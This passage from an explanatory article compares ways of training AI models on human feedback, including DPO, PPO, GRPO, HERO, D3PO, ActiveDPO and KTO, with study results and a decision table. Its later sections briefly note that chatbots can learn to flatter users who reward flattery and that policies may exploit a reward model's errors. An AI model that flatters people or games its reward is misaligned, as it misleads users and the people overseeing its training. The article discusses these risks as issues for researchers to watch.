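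Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and descriptions generally did best. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons became much less accurate, while those trained on descriptions held up better. However, accuracy was a poor guide to how well agents performed, since some agents were weak despite being trained with reward models that closely matched the true reward, and others were good despite a poor match.

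A program gave all the feedback in this study. It calculated ratings from the true reward, using a scale set in advance from sample behaviour, so it could not become stricter over time or run out of higher ratings for better behaviour. It also skipped comparisons between segments with nearly equal rewards, the ones people find hardest to judge. The study is good evidence that ratings contain enough information to train an agent, but it can't show how much of that information remains when a person gives the ratings.

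### Stored answers against fresh ones

Wang and colleagues also used their data to train chatbots. DPO learned from the stored pairs, while two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, used the same prompts but generated new answers, which a reward model rated. A language model judged the results on two standard tests.

| Training method | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard | Average answer length (characters) |
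|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, weighted by strength | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

Both reinforcement learning algorithms did better than DPO on these tests, but DPO learned only from the comparisons, while the reward model had also learned from the ratings. The choice of algorithm also made a large difference. On Arena Hard, REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points with the same reward model, whereas PPO beat the better version of DPO by only 6. REINFORCE's answers were also about 45% longer than DPO's. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and Wang and colleagues take REINFORCE's high score there as a sign that the extra text was useful.

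Lambert reads several other studies as showing that reinforcement learning usually beats DPO by a small margin. Two likely reasons, he writes, are that DPO learns from answers that earlier or different models wrote and that it can lower the probability of good answers along with bad ones.

Meta's work on AI characters shows how quickly stored judgements become less useful. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models, adding new batches of comparisons as the characters changed. The model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of that month's judgements but only 57.2% of those in the October batch. Adding the October data raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%. A developer whose product changes every few weeks would need new judgements even if the old collection were very large.

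Meta also tested with live users whether newer training prompts improved the model. It trained two versions from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. Both versions generated their own answers during training, so only the age of the prompts differed. The version trained on newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on Meta's measure of how much active users engaged and 1.6% higher on its measure of how widely people engaged.

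A separate A/B test compared two update rules, online DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Online DPO generates new answers during training and turns their ratings into preference pairs. GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

Suppose four answers get rewards of 3.0, 2.9, 1.0 and 0. Online DPO would typically pair the best with the worst and ignore the other two. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 1.725, from each reward, which gives advantages of about +1.28, +1.18, −0.73 and −1.73 before any rescaling. It therefore learns from all four answers, including the second, which is almost as good as the best.

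The GRPO model raised breadth of engagement by 1.52% over the online DPO model. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO uses every answer's reward. But the experiment did not test human scores against human comparisons, since in both versions the answers were rated by a reward model trained mainly on annotators' comparisons. The result suggests that when a program can rate every answer, reducing those ratings to pairs wastes some information.

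The choice of answer pairs affects how quickly DPO approaches its best policy, even when the loss stays the same. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) analyses this effect. When DPO draws pairs uniformly from all possible answers, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. If half the error remains each time, an error of 0.1 falls to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. When some pairs instead combine an answer the current policy has come to favour with one it has come to avoid, the error roughly squares at each step near the solution, so 0.1 falls to 0.01, then 0.0001.

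The proof applies to a small, idealised problem in which the program knows the exact update. It concerns the number of training steps, and using fewer steps does not necessarily mean using fewer human judgements. In tests on language models with equal computing budgets, a practical version of the method beat ordinary DPO by 7.4% on one dataset and 5.4% on another.

### Live scores against live comparisons: HERO and D3PO

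Image generation provides a more direct test with people. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Each removal is an action, and the finished picture is the result of a whole rollout.

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023) introduced D3PO, which adapts DPO to this process. The model makes two pictures from the same prompt, a person picks the better one or declares a tie, and the program applies a preference loss to every noise-removal step. People judge new pictures as the model learns, so D3PO has a live trainer but no reward model.

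Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, used scores. In each round of their method:

1. The model makes a batch of 64 or 128 pictures.
2. A person marks each one good or bad and chooses the best of the good ones.
3. A small network learns to represent the pictures as lists of numbers, so that good pictures end up close to the best one and bad pictures far from it.
4. Each picture's reward is its similarity to the best one, and a policy-gradient update uses these rewards.
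5. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good pictures.

D3PO and HERO were both tested on teaching a model to draw a normal human hand, which the original model did 11.9% of the time. D3PO raised this to 33.3% with about 5,000 pieces of human feedback, while HERO raised it to 34.2% with 1,152, less than a quarter as many.

This doesn't mean that a score is worth four comparisons. Hiranaka and colleagues took D3PO's result from the D3PO paper rather than rerunning the method, so different people judged the hands. HERO's final pictures also started from noise that had already produced good results, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the kind of feedback. And HERO's feedback isn't all scores, because choosing the best picture in each batch is a comparison.

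On another prompt, a narcissus by a spring, HERO raised the success rate from 40% to 91% with 512 marks. When the reward was 1 for good pictures and 0 for bad ones, the rate reached 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the basic scores, and the rest came from the graded reward, which requires choosing a best picture.

On some prompts, collecting human scores was barely worth the effort. For mountains seen from a train window, HERO reached a 99.5% success rate, but having a language model reword the prompt reached 93.8% without any human scores. For a black cat in a cardboard box, rewording didn't help, and HERO raised the success rate from 42% to 75%.

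HERO mostly trained for one prompt at a time, though some preferences carried over to related prompts. Stored preference pairs can cover many prompts. Diffusion-DPO, which Hiranaka and colleagues cite, learned from 851,000 pairs. Collecting that many takes far more human work than HERO did, but a developer can reuse them. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, notes that a reward model can also rate pictures for new prompts, whereas direct methods such as D3PO need preference data for each round of training.

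### What the theory predicts

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculated how many preference pairs each route needs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and that the policy chooses answers using a weighted sum of d_P features. With *n* pairs, and leaving out constants and the cost of the penalty, the error is about

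- √(d_R / n) for a reward model followed by reinforcement learning
- d_P / (βn) for DPO

If the designer sets β to about √(d_P / n), DPO's error becomes √(d_P / n). Which method needs less data then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. Suppose a robot's reward depends on 10 features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, while its policy needs 1,000 to control all its joints. For an error of 0.1, the reward model needs about 10 / 0.1² = 1,000 pairs and DPO needs about 100,000. If both need the same number of features, neither method has a clear advantage.

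This agrees with the common observation that judging a performance is easier than giving one. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to be larger in tasks with many steps. But DPO does better when no weighted sum of the chosen features can express what people want. The reward model then has an error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce its error by adjusting β.

The result is hard to apply to chatbots, because the reward model and the policy are often neural networks of similar size and neither has a meaningful count of features. Both methods in the analysis also learn from comparisons, so the analysis supports using reward models in some tasks but not using scores over comparisons.

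### The case for DPO

DPO's biggest practical advantage is that a small team can run it. The loss needs only the probabilities that two models assign to existing text. Rafailov and colleagues found that with almost no tuning, DPO did as well as or better than earlier methods, including those based on PPO. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*. Training took about two hours with the smallest sets of pairs and up to a day with the largest.

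Developers can also reuse stored pairs, training ten versions of a model on the same judgements to see which settings work best. With live scores, every version behaves differently and needs its own trainer, so ten versions take ten times as much human time. Lambert thinks faster experiments largely explain why developers of leading models have kept using DPO even though it performs slightly worse, since the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm. Meta uses DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style before the main reinforcement learning stage.

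Comparisons don't need a common scale either, so it doesn't matter if one annotator is more generous than another. The difficulty of the prompt also cancels out, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. With scores, a decent answer to a hard question might get 5 out of 10 while a poor answer to an easy one gets 7.

Adding more pairs does not always improve a model proportionally. Bernardelle and Demartini trained models on between 20% and 100% of a collection of 67,248 pairs, three times at each size. They measured improvement as the trained model's win rate against the original minus its loss rate. Larger samples generally did better, but the average dipped at 60% and results varied widely between runs. Training on 6,048 conversational pairs gave a best improvement of 7.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 8.3 points from a different set of 50,880. Combining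 three collections gave 19.1 points, so variety seems to have mattered more than the number of pairs.

Choosing carefully which pairs to label can further reduce the number needed. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 possible pairs, and asked for labels on only 50. They then trained the model with DPO, generated new answers and chose another 50 pairs to label.

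To choose a pair, the program calculates the direction *g* in which learning from it would change the model's weights. It selects the pair with the highest value of

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where *V* adds up the directions of the pairs people have already labelled. Suppose the labelled pairs have built up a total of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A new pair that points in the first direction has a value of 1/√10, or 0.32, and one that points in the second has a value of 1. The program asks about the second pair, because the model has had less practice with whatever it tests.

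In tests with three language models on summaries and long answers, ActiveDPO generally achieved higher rewards with the same number of labels than random selection and two earlier methods did. In one test, its lead had disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect the choice of pairs to matter less when labels are very noisy or models are larger.

The ActiveDPO experiments used a reward model in place of human annotators and used the same model to grade the results, so the labels were perfectly consistent with the final test, as a person's would not be. ActiveDPO also loses one of DPO's advantages, because someone has to be available to label new answers in every round.

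### KTO: scores without a live trainer

Many products have single answers marked good or bad, but no comparisons between answers. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, describes a method for learning from such marks, which Williams and colleagues used in their experiments on manipulation. KTO learns from scores, as COACH does, but it can use stored answers and a fixed reference model, as DPO does.

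*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss. The program first measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to give an answer:

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

It compares *r* with a baseline z₀, the KL divergence between the two models. The loss for one answer is then

- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the mark is "good"
- λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the mark is "bad"

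The weights λ_D and λ_U let the designer balance good and bad marks. If users give nine good marks for every bad one, setting λ_U to nine times λ_D gives both equal total weight.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of an answer, so *r* is 0.69. With z₀ at 0.2 and both β and the weights at 1, the loss is 0.38 if the mark is "good" and 0.62 if it is "bad". Further training will raise the answer's probability if the mark is "good" and lower it if the mark is "bad".

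KTO and DPO also respond differently to surprising labels. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets most wrong, which helps if those pairs are difficult and hurts if they are mislabelled. KTO's loss is steepest near the baseline and flattens on both sides. With β at 1, an answer 5 units from the baseline has about one-fortieth as much influence as one at the baseline. A thumbs-down on an answer the model strongly favours therefore has little effect, whether it is justified or a mistake.

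A developer can split each preference pair into one good answer and one bad answer and train on them with KTO. This loses information when both answers are good, because the slightly worse one is marked "bad". Individual ratings often can't be converted into preference pairs, because a pair needs two answers to the same question. If a thousand users each rate one answer to a different question, the developer can't form any pairs from their ratings.

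KTO doesn't need paired answers, but a chatbot trained with it will still learn to flatter users if they reward flattery. *KTO* leaves training on newly generated answers to future work, and a chatbot that learns only from stored answers isn't corrected when it develops new habits.

### Making the choice

A small trial in which both methods get the same amount of human labelling time is more informative than a published label count. A designer could spend three hours collecting scores and three hours collecting comparisons, train a policy on each, and have people who didn't do the labelling choose between the results without knowing which method produced them.

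Such a trial can detect only large differences. If people prefer one policy 65% of the time, about 100 choices are enough to put that rate three standard errors above 50%. If they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes about 900 choices. If the trial shows no clear winner, the designer can choose based on who is available and what data already exists.

| Situation | Sensible starting point | What to watch for |
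|---|---|---|
| A large set of preference pairs already exists and nobody can supervise training | DPO | Old pairs may not cover the new model's mistakes |
| Users have left thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers | KTO | Users may reward the wrong thing or stay silent |
| One person is teaching a robot a simple behaviour | Live scores with TAMER or COACH | Late scores and changing standards |
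| Many annotators use a rating scale differently | Comparisons, or ratings compared only within each person | Comparisons hide whether both outputs are bad |
| Annotators must read two long answers carefully anyway | Both ratings and comparisons, with the strength of each preference | Close cases produce many unusable labels |
| Rollouts are cheap, judgements are scarce and the goal is simpler than the behaviour | A reward model followed by reinforcement learning | The policy may exploit the reward model's errors |
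| Only a few hundred judgements are affordable, but someone can give them in rounds | HERO-style scoring for a narrow task, or DPO with selected pairs for a broad one | Published savings may shrink with real annotators |
| A product changes every few weeks | Fresh judgements on the latest version, with DPO for urgent fixes | Reward models trained on old batches lose accuracy |
| Users' replies say what was wrong | Scores combined with hints, as in OpenClaw-RL | A judge may misread politeness or sarcasm |
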